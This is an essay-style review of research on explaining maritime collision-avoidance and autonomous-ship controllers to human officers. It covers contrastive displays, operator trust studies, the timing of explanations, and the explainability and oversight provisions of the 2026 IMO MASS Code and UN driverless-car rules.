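Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display for an officer who supervises a collision avoidance system. The system proposes a manoeuvre, and the officer either approves it or takes control. The display compares the proposed route with two alternatives and gives one reason for preferring it to each.

The system is a hand-written planner. It starts from the autopilot's speed and course, tries various changes to them, and predicts where each would take the ship and how close other vessels would come. It picks the cheapest route, follows it for five seconds and plans again. The cost of a route $\tau$ in situation $S$ is a sum of separate costs:

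$$\phi(S,\tau)=\sum_{f} f(S,\tau)$$

There are seven of these. One is for collision risk, two cover COLREGs compliance and transitions between manoeuvres, two penalise departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and two penalise changes from the previous plan's speed and course.

The first comparison is with the original route, which the ship would follow if it did nothing. The second is with the optimal route of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. Jose and colleagues chose the kind themselves for each encounter, guessing what a seafarer would want to ask about.

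To find the reason, the program compares the two routes cost by cost and selects the one on which the proposed route saves the most:

$$f_{\text{exp}}=\arg\min_{f}\,\big[f(S,\tau^{*})-f(S,\tau')\big]$$

Here $\tau^{*}$ is the proposed route and $\tau'$ is the alternative. The formula takes a minimum because the largest saving is the most negative difference.

Suppose another ship is approaching head-on and the planner proposes a turn to starboard. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the costs that don't matter here.

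| Cost | Proposed turn to starboard | Original route | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 60 | 9 |
| COLREGs compliance | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Departure from planned course | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 80 | 41 |

The turn to starboard's largest advantage over the original route is in collision risk, where its cost is 55 points lower. Its largest advantage over the turn to port is in compliance, where its cost is 20 points lower. These points would mean nothing to an officer, so the program expresses collision risk as the distance at the closest point of approach and compliance as the number of a rule. The officer would learn that the proposed route passes the other ship at a greater distance than the original one, and that it follows Rule 14, which requires ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard.

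Juozapaitis and colleagues use nearly the same subtraction for RL, but the planner actually chooses its route by adding up these costs, so the reason on the display is one of the factors that determined the choice. A similar display for a controller trained with PPO would not guarantee this.

A true reason can still be one-sided, because the program selects reasons only from the costs that favour the proposed route. Suppose a third vessel to starboard raises the collision cost of the proposed starboard turn to 20, while the collision cost of the turn to port is only 2. The total costs are now 32 for starboard and 34 for port, so the planner still chooses starboard, and the display still gives Rule 14 as the reason. It doesn't show that the turn to port would be much safer by the planner's estimate, or that the two totals are almost equal. An officer who could call the other ship and agree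 to pass on the other side would want to know both.

The explanation appears before the manoeuvre starts. The program simulates the ship and the surrounding traffic in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, and then explains that future decision. This gives the officer time to think, provided the other vessels move as predicted. The display shows all three routes on a map, with dots whose spacing indicates speed. It lists the planned courses and speeds, the two reasons, and details of the other vessels beside the map.

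### Sixteen decisions

Four experienced mariners tried the display. All held, or had once held, a deck officer's certificate at management level. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather, and could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. The simulated vessel was an agile eight-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots. The other vessels sailed in straight lines and never took avoiding action.

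| Trial | Other vessels | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | One | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Two, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Two, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

The three officers who declined in the third trial wanted to contact the other vessels and take an alternative manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. They seem to have understood the proposal, but they could contact other vessels and the planner could not. A better explanation of the planner's costs would not have changed that. One participant, who must have been the fourth officer because no one else accepted the proposal, said the alternative route had made it easier to accept in this trial.

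Officers looking at the same display reached opposite decisions. The study had no standard for deciding who was right and no trials without explanations. Jose and colleagues had hoped to learn whether contrastive explanations help officers judge when to accept a manoeuvre, and they acknowledge that the question needs further work.

The officers also rated the explanations from 0 to 10. They found them useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information for a decision, perhaps partly because it lacked the plotting tools and camera views that navigators normally have.

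The evidence on workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The questionnaire asked how the explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly, and Jose and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign of extra workload. They conclude that explanations are most valuable with several vessels and can be a burden in simple encounters, but they base this contrast on a few comments. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first trial because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when there were several ships.

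The conclusion is still plausible, and it leads to a sensible proposal to show explanations only when an officer asks for them. But an officer who has misread a situation may see no reason to ask.

The officers' other comments may be the most useful result. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative route themselves. One thought comparisons with slowing down were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow to avoid a collision. The officers also suggested alternatives that pass other vessels at different distances and times. One expected the comparisons to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly, so a poor choice is harder to undo. The simulated boat was much smaller and more responsive. Four people are enough to find design problems like these, but too few to measure how much the design helps. Jose and colleagues also warn that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

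### A survey with only correct advice

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that reached more people. It was sent to professionals, students and alumni through the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 finished. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who stated their experience had spent more than six years at sea. Most of those who quit did so in the first ten minutes. People who disliked the idea of AI-supported decision making may have been more likely to quit, so the finishers' generally positive attitude to technology may not be typical.

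Respondents imagined that they were the captain and that the officer of the watch had called them to the bridge late. They looked at still images of the chart and the surrounding traffic, and described what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", which gave a decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. The assistant was a mock-up. The researchers had prepared its output, and its decision was always correct.

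The first scenario was an encounter in which the rules left little doubt. The second was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. After each, respondents filled in questionnaires about their trust in the assistant and the quality of its explanations.

Trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios, or by age or experience at sea, although the difference between age groups in the denser scenario was close to significant (p = 0.062). Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements about it. They also tended to disagree that it had changed what they intended to do.

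The respondents had mostly judged the situations correctly before they saw the assistant's advice, which was also correct, so they had little reason to change their answers. People who relied on the assistant completely and people who ignored it would often have given the same answers. The survey therefore can't show whether experienced officers ignore such an assistant or whether they would reject bad advice. Trust stayed steady, as one would hope when the assistant was right both times, but that isn't evidence that trust would fall if the assistant were wrong.

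The survey can't isolate the effect of the explanations because no group saw the decision without the importance scores. The scores also explained little. A high score for the rudder doesn't show which vessel made a turn necessary or which rule applied, the first things an officer would want to know in the second scenario.

People also answered the explanation questionnaire less consistently than the trust questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently. In the two scenarios it was 0.91 and 0.94 for the trust questionnaire, but only 0.63 and 0.61 for the explanation questionnaire. A further analysis found that the explanation questionnaire's eight questions measured three separate things, so a single total for "explanation quality" would mean little.

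Two of the eight questions show how such a total could mislead. One asked whether the assistant's outputs were very predictable, and the other whether respondents would override the assistant if they disagreed with it. Respondents who agreed with these two tended to disagree with the others, so Jirak and colleagues reversed the scores for both. An assistant therefore lost points if officers found it very predictable or were prepared to overrule it. But being prepared to overrule the assistant is part of supervising it, and explanations should make that easier when the assistant is wrong.

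In their written comments, respondents saw the assistant as a way to save time, build a picture of the traffic and give young officers confidence. But they also worried about failed sensors, false or jammed GPS signals, extra alarms, and encounters that develop in several stages. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Young officers would gain the most confidence from the assistant, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

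### Showing what the system has detected

Other maritime researchers have concentrated on whether transparency improves situation awareness. On a bridge, situation awareness means noticing a ferry, understanding that it is on a collision course, and predicting where it will be in six minutes. An officer also needs to know what the collision avoidance system has detected, because its picture of the traffic may differ from the officer's.

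*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study tested how transparency affected their situation awareness, mental workload and performance. According to Jose and colleagues, the study's approach divides the system's work into stages and adds a layer of information to the display for each one. The layers for the earlier stages can show what the system has detected and how it interprets the situation, and the layers for the later stages can show what it plans to do.

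Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025), who set out the plan for the Antwerp survey in *From Sea to System*, interpret the result to mean that transparency can improve seafarers' situation awareness, but that the benefit may depend on how complex the traffic is and how much of the system's reasoning the display shows. A designer therefore can't assume that a transparency layer that helps in open water will also help in a busy strait.

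In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) had navigators try a mock-up of a route-suggesting system in a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a ship's bridge. An electronic chart showed the suggested route, which either avoided another vessel or kept to the present course and speed, as the COLREGs required. Afterwards the navigators discussed whether they could trust and interpret the system, and how to improve it. Seeing the route helped them understand what the system would do, but they also needed to know which vessels it had taken into account.

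That second request matters because a reason can't reveal what the system has missed. Suppose the system fails to detect a fishing boat and proposes a turn towards it. The explanation "Turning to pass the ferry at a greater distance" would be true, but it wouldn't alert the officer to the danger. If the chart marked every vessel the system had detected, the officer could look out of the window and see that the fishing boat was missing from the chart.

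Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the study that officers should be able to carry out an alternative action easily, and that the system should explain how it built up its picture of the situation. Although the first recommendation is not about explanation, an officer gains little from learning that a manoeuvre is wrong if changing it takes too long.

Madsen and other colleagues tested situation awareness more directly in a later simulator experiment, published in 2025. They used a standard technique, interrupting the simulation to ask people what was happening and what would happen next. According to Jirak, Maes and colleagues, transparency did not improve all levels of situation awareness equally, and designers have to match the amount of information to what people can take in. Zhang and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that transparency layers do not consistently improve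 situation awareness.

These studies broadly agree, but they are not independent. Madsen and Brandsæter also worked on the contrastive display, and van de Merwe was a co-author of the 2025 experiment. Confirmation from another group using different methods and displays would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### Operators on shore

Zhang and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment on remote operation, run in a bridge simulator, that compared radar alone with radar plus a camera that had a limited field of view. The operator was given no explanation of any controller, but adding the camera led to a more cautious and safer manoeuvre, in which the operator slowed down before turning sharply. The operator also said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

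In a study of 32 people that Zhang and colleagues cite, the most common recommendation on decision support for remote operators was better tracking of how close other vessels would come, to give earlier warning of a collision. Seventeen participants asked for this. Eleven wanted cameras with a 360-degree view, and five wanted large displays showing all their vessels at once.

Operators may still find explanations useful even if they don't ask for them, since people rarely ask for something they have never seen. The officers in the study by Jose and colleagues liked the contrastive explanations once they had tried them. But the findings above suggest that an operator who can't see a nearby vessel needs a better view of it before a better explanation of why the controller turned.

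### Understanding and trust

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. They conclude that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Trust also depends on whether the system is reliable and predictable, whether it helps with the task, and what people learned to expect in training.

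Most of the support for this finding comes from research on people other than seafarers. For the claim that explanations consistently improve understanding, Zhang and colleagues cite only Ranjan and colleagues' review of experiments with cars. This repeats the earlier evidence and doesn't separately show that ship officers respond in the same way. Many of the 100 studies, including interviews, risk models, design sketches and other reviews, don't test explanations.

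Even so, the conclusion is probably right, since a good explanation shouldn't always raise trust. Zhang and colleagues also repeat the criticism that most guidelines for making ships transparent and trustworthy are based on subjective experience and have had little testing.

One small test suggests that people can lose trust in advice for a poor reason, namely that it came without an explanation. In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues built an adviser that applies hand-written versions of the COLREGs. It identifies the type of encounter, recommends giving way or holding course, and can list every fact behind its recommendation. Seventeen university students who were new to navigation tools tried it, and 59% reported less trust in recommendations that came without an explanation.

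Most types of explanation either raised the students' trust or made no difference, but counterfactual explanations sometimes lowered it. El-Mihoub and colleagues suggest that students saw different recommendations for similar situations and thought the system was inconsistent. But the COLREGs can require different actions in similar situations. If another vessel's bearing changes by a few degrees, a head-on encounter can become a crossing, and both ships' duties change. An experienced officer would expect the advice to change at that point, and might trust the system less if it didn't.

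Officers might also catch mistakes that students would miss. In one of the paper's sample explanations, the other vessel is on the ship's port side and the ship must give way under Rule 15. But under that rule, a ship gives way to a vessel on its starboard side. The recommendation to give way appears correct, because the accompanying list of facts puts the ship on the other vessel's port side. The sentence has apparently swapped the two vessels. Even when anyone can trace the logic, the sentences based on it need to be checked separately, preferably by someone who knows the rules.

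Seafarers' reported trust may also differ from their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe bridge-simulator exercises in which some of the ship's systems were compromised. Among the cadets, 82.5% reported only slight trust, as did 66.6% of the experienced navigators. Yet many kept trusting the compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned what their instructors had prepared. Officers in an experiment may likewise trust advice because researchers prepared it, and in the Antwerp survey that trust would have been justified.

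## Why can an accurate explanation still fail the operator?

Suppose a ship with a learned collision-avoidance controller meets another ship head-on and begins to turn to starboard. A screen on the bridge attributes the turn to the other ship's distance (0.6), heading (0.3) and speed (0.1). These scores may describe the network perfectly, but the officer still has to decide whether to take over. The scores don't show where the turn will end, they change with every new command, and they can make the turn look justified without letting the officer check whether it is.

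### What operators ask

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, start from Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, whose three levels (perceiving, understanding and projecting) describe a person's knowledge of a situation. Chen and colleagues use three matching levels for what a display should show about a machine:

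- **Level 1:** what the machine is doing, its goals and the action it proposes.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

In the head-on encounter, a level 1 display might read "turning 25° to starboard". Level 2 could add that the other ship is head-on and that shallow water rules out a turn to port. Level 3 could add that the ships will pass half a mile apart if the other one holds its course.

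Endsley's levels build on one another, but an operator may not need all three of Chen's. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted result may be enough. That leaves out level 2, the reasons, which most methods for explaining RL controllers try to supply.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) collects similar lists from several researchers. Some of these lists also include the raw data the system is using, the system's limitations and how it might go wrong. The table matches these kinds of questions to the explanations covered so far. The levels are Chen's, but assigning each question to a level is partly a matter of judgement.

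| Officer's question | Level | What could answer it | Difficulty with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has it detected? | 1 | A chart marking every vessel among its inputs | The officer has to spot what is missing |
| What will it do next? | 1 | A predicted path | The network may compute only the next command, so a simulator has to supply the rest |
| Why this manoeuvre and not another? | 2 | A contrastive explanation | The network may not have compared the two |
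| Which rule applies? | 2 | A separate check of the path against the COLREGs | The reward may contain no rules |
| How sure is it? | 3 | An error estimate that someone has tested | A network can be decisive and wrong |
| When will it fail? | 3 | Test results for each kind of condition | Nobody may have tested tonight's conditions |

Feature attributions mainly suit developers and answer none of these questions directly. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a maritime study whose participants called the variables and weightings behind recommendations critical to their trust. That makes sense for advice an officer has time to review item by item, but it is less clear that anyone wants the weightings behind a rudder command that will change in a few seconds.

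If a controller's reward contains no term for the COLREGs, as in Yoshioka and Hashimoto's controller, then it isn't applying any rule, even when it turns to starboard exactly as Rule 14 requires. A separate program could truthfully display "this path complies with Rule 14". But an officer who read "turning because of Rule 14" would expect, without good reason, that the controller would follow the rules in the next encounter too.

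Confidence is also easy to misreport. A policy trained with PPO gives each action a probability, which is how likely the network is to choose that action in the current state. An officer who sees a probability of 0.98 could mistake it for a 98% chance that the action will work, when it means only that the network will almost certainly choose it. The probability may be just as high in a state unlike any in the training data.

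A single figure would also combine several kinds of doubt that the National Academies separate. The radar data may be poor, the system may have mistaken a crossing encounter for a head-on one, the other ship may do something unexpected, or the chosen turn may not be enough. An officer could radio the other ship to settle doubt about what it will do, but only if the display showed that this was the problem.

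### Six minutes and 3,600 decisions

Suppose the two ships in the head-on encounter are 3 nautical miles apart and each is making 15 knots, or 15 nautical miles an hour. They close at 30 knots, so the time until they meet is

$$t=\frac{3}{15+15}\ \text{hours}=0.1\ \text{hours}=6\ \text{minutes}$$

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 3,600 decisions in six minutes. If it had eight inputs and five commands, like the Trondheim trees, a display that explained every decision would show 40 scores each time and 144,000 in all. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's controller sets the rudder every five seconds, so it would make only 72 decisions, but the officer would still get a new explanation each time while trying to watch the other ship.

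The officer can't use all six minutes either. Suppose the controller should begin its turn when the ships are 2 miles apart, and the officer can still turn safely by hand until they are 1 mile apart. The distance between the ships shrinks by a mile every two minutes, so if the controller doesn't turn when it should, the officer has two minutes to notice, work out whether a late turn is coming, and act. The message "turn to starboard planned at 1.5 miles" would help because the officer could wait one minute to see whether the turn began and still have another minute to take over.

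Drivers have only seconds to respond when an automated car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, distinguishes the *time budget*, which runs from the car's request until the automation disengages, from the *takeover time*, which ends with the driver's first conscious input. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which the request came when the car was seven seconds from a collision ahead. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 participants. Researchers chose these values for their experiments, so they aren't legal limits, but they indicate how little time a driver may have.

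The officer's two minutes are about 17 times as long as the driver's seven seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 16-word explanation would take four seconds to read, with the driver's eyes off the road. That is more than half the time available to a driver who has seven seconds, and all of it for one who has four. Takeover times may also understate how long drivers need, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead.

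A remote operator may lose much of the extra time that ships allow. Zhang and colleagues describe a concept in which one person supervises up to six ships in open water with little traffic, spending about ten minutes on each ship every hour. If a six-minute encounter begins at a random moment, there is a 73% chance that the operator won't look at that ship before it ends (44 of the 60 possible starting minutes). Something then has to call the operator, who hasn't been following events. The operator would need to see the traffic and the planned path before being given any reason for the latest command.

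### When to explain

The National Academies' committee expects people who are short of time to decide mainly from a real-time display. It expects explanations to improve their understanding of the system for next time.

Researchers disagree about how much of a system's reasoning to show operators in real time. Some argue that live information matters more when a system learns, because operators' understanding of it goes out of date. Others reply that busy operators can't review a machine's reasoning, so it belongs in training, briefings and debriefings. If engineers train a controller once and then install it, outdated understanding is mostly a concern after a software update, but limited attention is a concern on any busy bridge. Detailed attributions therefore probably belong in a debriefing, where an officer can replay the encounter and pause it at the moment the rudder moved.

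A briefing can cover the controller's known limits, as it did for the drivers who reacted faster after learning that their car might miss hazards. During the voyage, the system could provide explanations on request, as Jose and colleagues propose.

The system could also alert the officer only when something unusual happens, such as a change in the planned path, a disagreement between the controller and its surrogate, or an input unlike anything in the training data. But someone has to set the threshold for what counts as unusual. Suppose the controller mishandles 10 of 1,000 encounters. A warning system catches nine of them, but also goes off in 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 false alarms. The officer sees about 59 warnings, of which only 15% are real.

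Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction between *compliance*, which is acting when a warning appears, and *reliance*, which in this narrower sense is taking no precautions when no warning appears. The 50 false alarms would reduce the officer's compliance. Reliance would make the one failure without a warning dangerous, since 940 of the 941 encounters without a warning involved no failure and gave the officer little reason to take precautions.

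Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the explanation to the risk and to the operator's state. Their framework would estimate workload from signs such as slow responses, and choose among an overview, a rationale, alternative actions or an explanation for an emergency takeover. This seems sensible, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong, since an operator who responds slowly may be thinking carefully rather than overloaded.

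### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation that arrives in time and addresses the right question can still do harm if people accept it merely because it is there. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

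Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got explanations with no useful information, such as that the meal was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third group got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

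| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people per group and only a lunch at stake, this is suggestive at best. The app was also a mock-up with scripted recommendations, so even the "informative" explanations described calculations that nobody had carried out, and participants had no way to tell.

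In a larger experiment, Shymanski asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. Some people also got an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Others got a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

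| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations did significantly better than those given empty ones. They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than people given no explanations, although the difference in average error between those two groups could be due to chance. Yet people were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were useful or empty.

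Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI works. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition, and fewer of those given bogus explanations followed the AI. People may be harder to sway about songs than about calories. Similarly, a bogus explanation might sway a cadet but not an officer with firm views on collision avoidance.

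Accurate information can also persuade people too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. One display showed only the model's overall verdict. The fullest display added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each.

| | Overall verdict only | Fullest display |
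|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

As in the invented case of the hundred manoeuvres, people made more correct decisions because they agreed with the AI more often. Following all of its advice would have scored 75%, higher than either group. These people lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, which complicates the usual worry about over-reliance. On a ship, though, the two mistakes are rarely equally serious.

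Showing the separate verdicts had no effect when they conflicted. When they agreed, participants followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had picked the cars so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. A ship's bridge display that reported "radar and camera agree" could have the same effect. Outside an experiment, agreement between two sources is often good evidence, but not if the same fog or software fault can mislead both.

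*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) attributes part of an increase in over-reliance to people's stronger sense of understanding and higher trust. People who trusted the AI more were more willing to adopt its correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when the AI was wrong. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, explanations raised trust whether they came as pictures, rules or ordinary language. But they didn't consistently raise questionnaire scores for how understandable and predictable the system was, where one would most expect explanations to help.

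### Uncertainty, training and practice

Showing uncertainty is the remedy with the best evidence. The National Academies report an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected an agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct acceptances by only another 2%, but correct rejections by another 14%. Operators need this pattern, which is the opposite of what happened with the used cars. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the three-level model, likewise report that operators performed better as agents became more transparent.

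These were simulations with military agents, and other results are more mixed. One study the National Academies cite found that showing uncertainty helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload. The uncertainty shown also has to be accurate. If a controller reports 90% confidence in 200 encounters, about 180 should turn out well, and someone has to check this, including in bad weather.

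Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions led people to wrong decisions, but the tutors followed them less often overall. The two groups didn't differ significantly when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone. If this carries over to ships, a fluent paragraph might help an experienced officer less than a highlighted chart, though one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

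Practice with feedback may do more than explanations. In Shymanski's experiment, people who got no explanations but saw the right answer after every case cut their average error by 0.36 years between practice and test, compared with 0.43 for those with useful explanations. A ship simulator could give officers the same kind of feedback. Instructors would plant faults in the controller and sometimes in its explanations, let the officers decide whether to take over, and show them afterward what was wrong. Failures would have to be much more common in training than at sea, so officers might come away too suspicious.

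Another option is to slow acceptance by having the officer enter a preferred manoeuvre before seeing the controller's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that research on AI advice has found such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Two minutes might be enough time for this step, but seven seconds would not be.

### Trusting the record instead

Some people would argue that operators need test results and a long record of good performance, and that explanations are a distraction. Few officers could explain how a gyrocompass works, but they trust it because it has pointed the right way for years.

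Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which a machine's reliability strongly influenced trust, and the National Academies cite a review in which information about reliability helped people calibrate their reliance. Explanations are more weakly linked to trust, though a good explanation should sometimes lower it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

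*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment with an image classifier that explanations changed how accurate people thought the system was, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. So an operator who has watched a controller succeed for months may still misjudge it because of the explanations it displays.

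A record also thins out quickly in unusual conditions. Suppose a controller has docked $n$ times without a failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 dockings, $p$ is 0.3%, which is reassuring. But if only ten of those dockings took place in a strong crosswind, $p$ for crosswind dockings is 26%. An officer about to dock in a gale therefore has almost no relevant record to rely on, and a major software update may make even that record obsolete.

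Lee and See, as Chen and colleagues summarise them, base trust on a system's performance, process and purpose. The record covers performance, but in conditions outside that record the officer has to rely on knowing how the controller works and what its designers built it to do. For a controller like Trondheim's, the most useful such fact would be that it was trained without wind. Its developers could state this in one sentence in the manual, without computing any attribution scores.

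## What do law, standards and safety cases ask of an explanation?

If a docking controller was trained without wind, its developers may leave that out of the manual unless someone requires them to mention it. The rules for autonomous ships now cover such operating limits in some detail but are vaguer about explanations.

### The code for autonomous ships

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is the first international code for autonomous ships. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, so a crewless passenger ferry falls outside it. It is also technology-neutral, so the same provisions apply to a hand-written planner and a controller trained by RL.

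In the Code, the IMO calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its use, whatever it is deciding. A strict reading would require an explanation of every rudder command. But the next sentence describes the aim as making sure that the relevant people understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with data sources and documentation that others can audit. A good manual and complete design records might satisfy that. The Code's definitions don't include "explainable", and its chapter on software contains no test for it.

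Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, proposes a reading between these two. On this reading, the person in charge must be able to judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, but nobody has to reconstruct every step of the computation. Calibrated trust requires something similar. A warning that the wind is stronger than anything in the training data would then count as an explanation, while a list of attribution scores probably wouldn't.

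The provisions on human oversight would be easier to test than the one on explainability. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to build situation awareness and take control. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system. The Code doesn't specify how much time is ample, but an assessor could put officers in a simulator and count how many take over safely in the time available.

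Operators should also always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without putting the task at risk. A remote operator supervising six ships at once would struggle to do this.

The Code's closest equivalent to the missing sentence about wind is the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a system can work as intended. Design documents should give limits such as the maximum wind speed and wave height, and the system should be able to detect whether it is within them. Taken literally, this would give the Trondheim controller a wind limit near zero until someone tested it in wind. If a critical system is about to exceed its limits, the operator should receive an alert with enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. The cause of an audible alert should be available on request.

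The Code's provisions on data are useful to accident investigators. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions. For a learned controller, that record would have to include its inputs, its commands and the version of the network. Investigators could then rerun the network and apply any explanation method, even one that didn't exist at the time of the accident.

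IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) emphasises that a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from an office on shore. Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap" if that person lacks the information, time or means to act. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say accountability becomes difficult if operators answer for automated decisions they can't understand.

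The Code does not yet fully address how people and machines work together. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, Saudi Arabia had proposed including human-automation interaction, but the Committee postponed the subject to an "experience-building phase", which it is due to plan in December 2026. The Cook Islands complained that the draft took too little account of the human element. The Committee expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

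Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to examine near misses, failed interventions and attempts to override a system under time pressure, rather than just count voyages without accidents. This would produce much of the evidence about explanations that shipping now lacks. Under the Code, remote operators should take part in validating a system in realistic scenarios before it is certified, which already offers a chance to gather such evidence.

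### The UN regulation for automated cars

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The rules come in two forms, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation under a separate treaty. The UN Regulation was not yet final in early October. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted only after a six-month period in which countries can object (United Nations treaty notice, 2026).

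A new global regulation requires driverless cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and to record data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation leaves much of the proof to the manufacturer. At the forum's March meeting on the draft, a co-chair of the group that wrote it explained that it relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, likewise found no single performance measure that a car must meet.

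An approach like this probably lets manufacturers decide whether to include explanations in their evidence. Officials are still working out what that evidence should look like. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on the subject, due for discussion in September. A working group will return to safety cases in December, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs also includes "end-to-end systems", networks that turn camera images into a path or a steering command. The discussion of these systems may matter most for RL, because they have few intermediate steps for an assessor to inspect.

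### The EU AI Act

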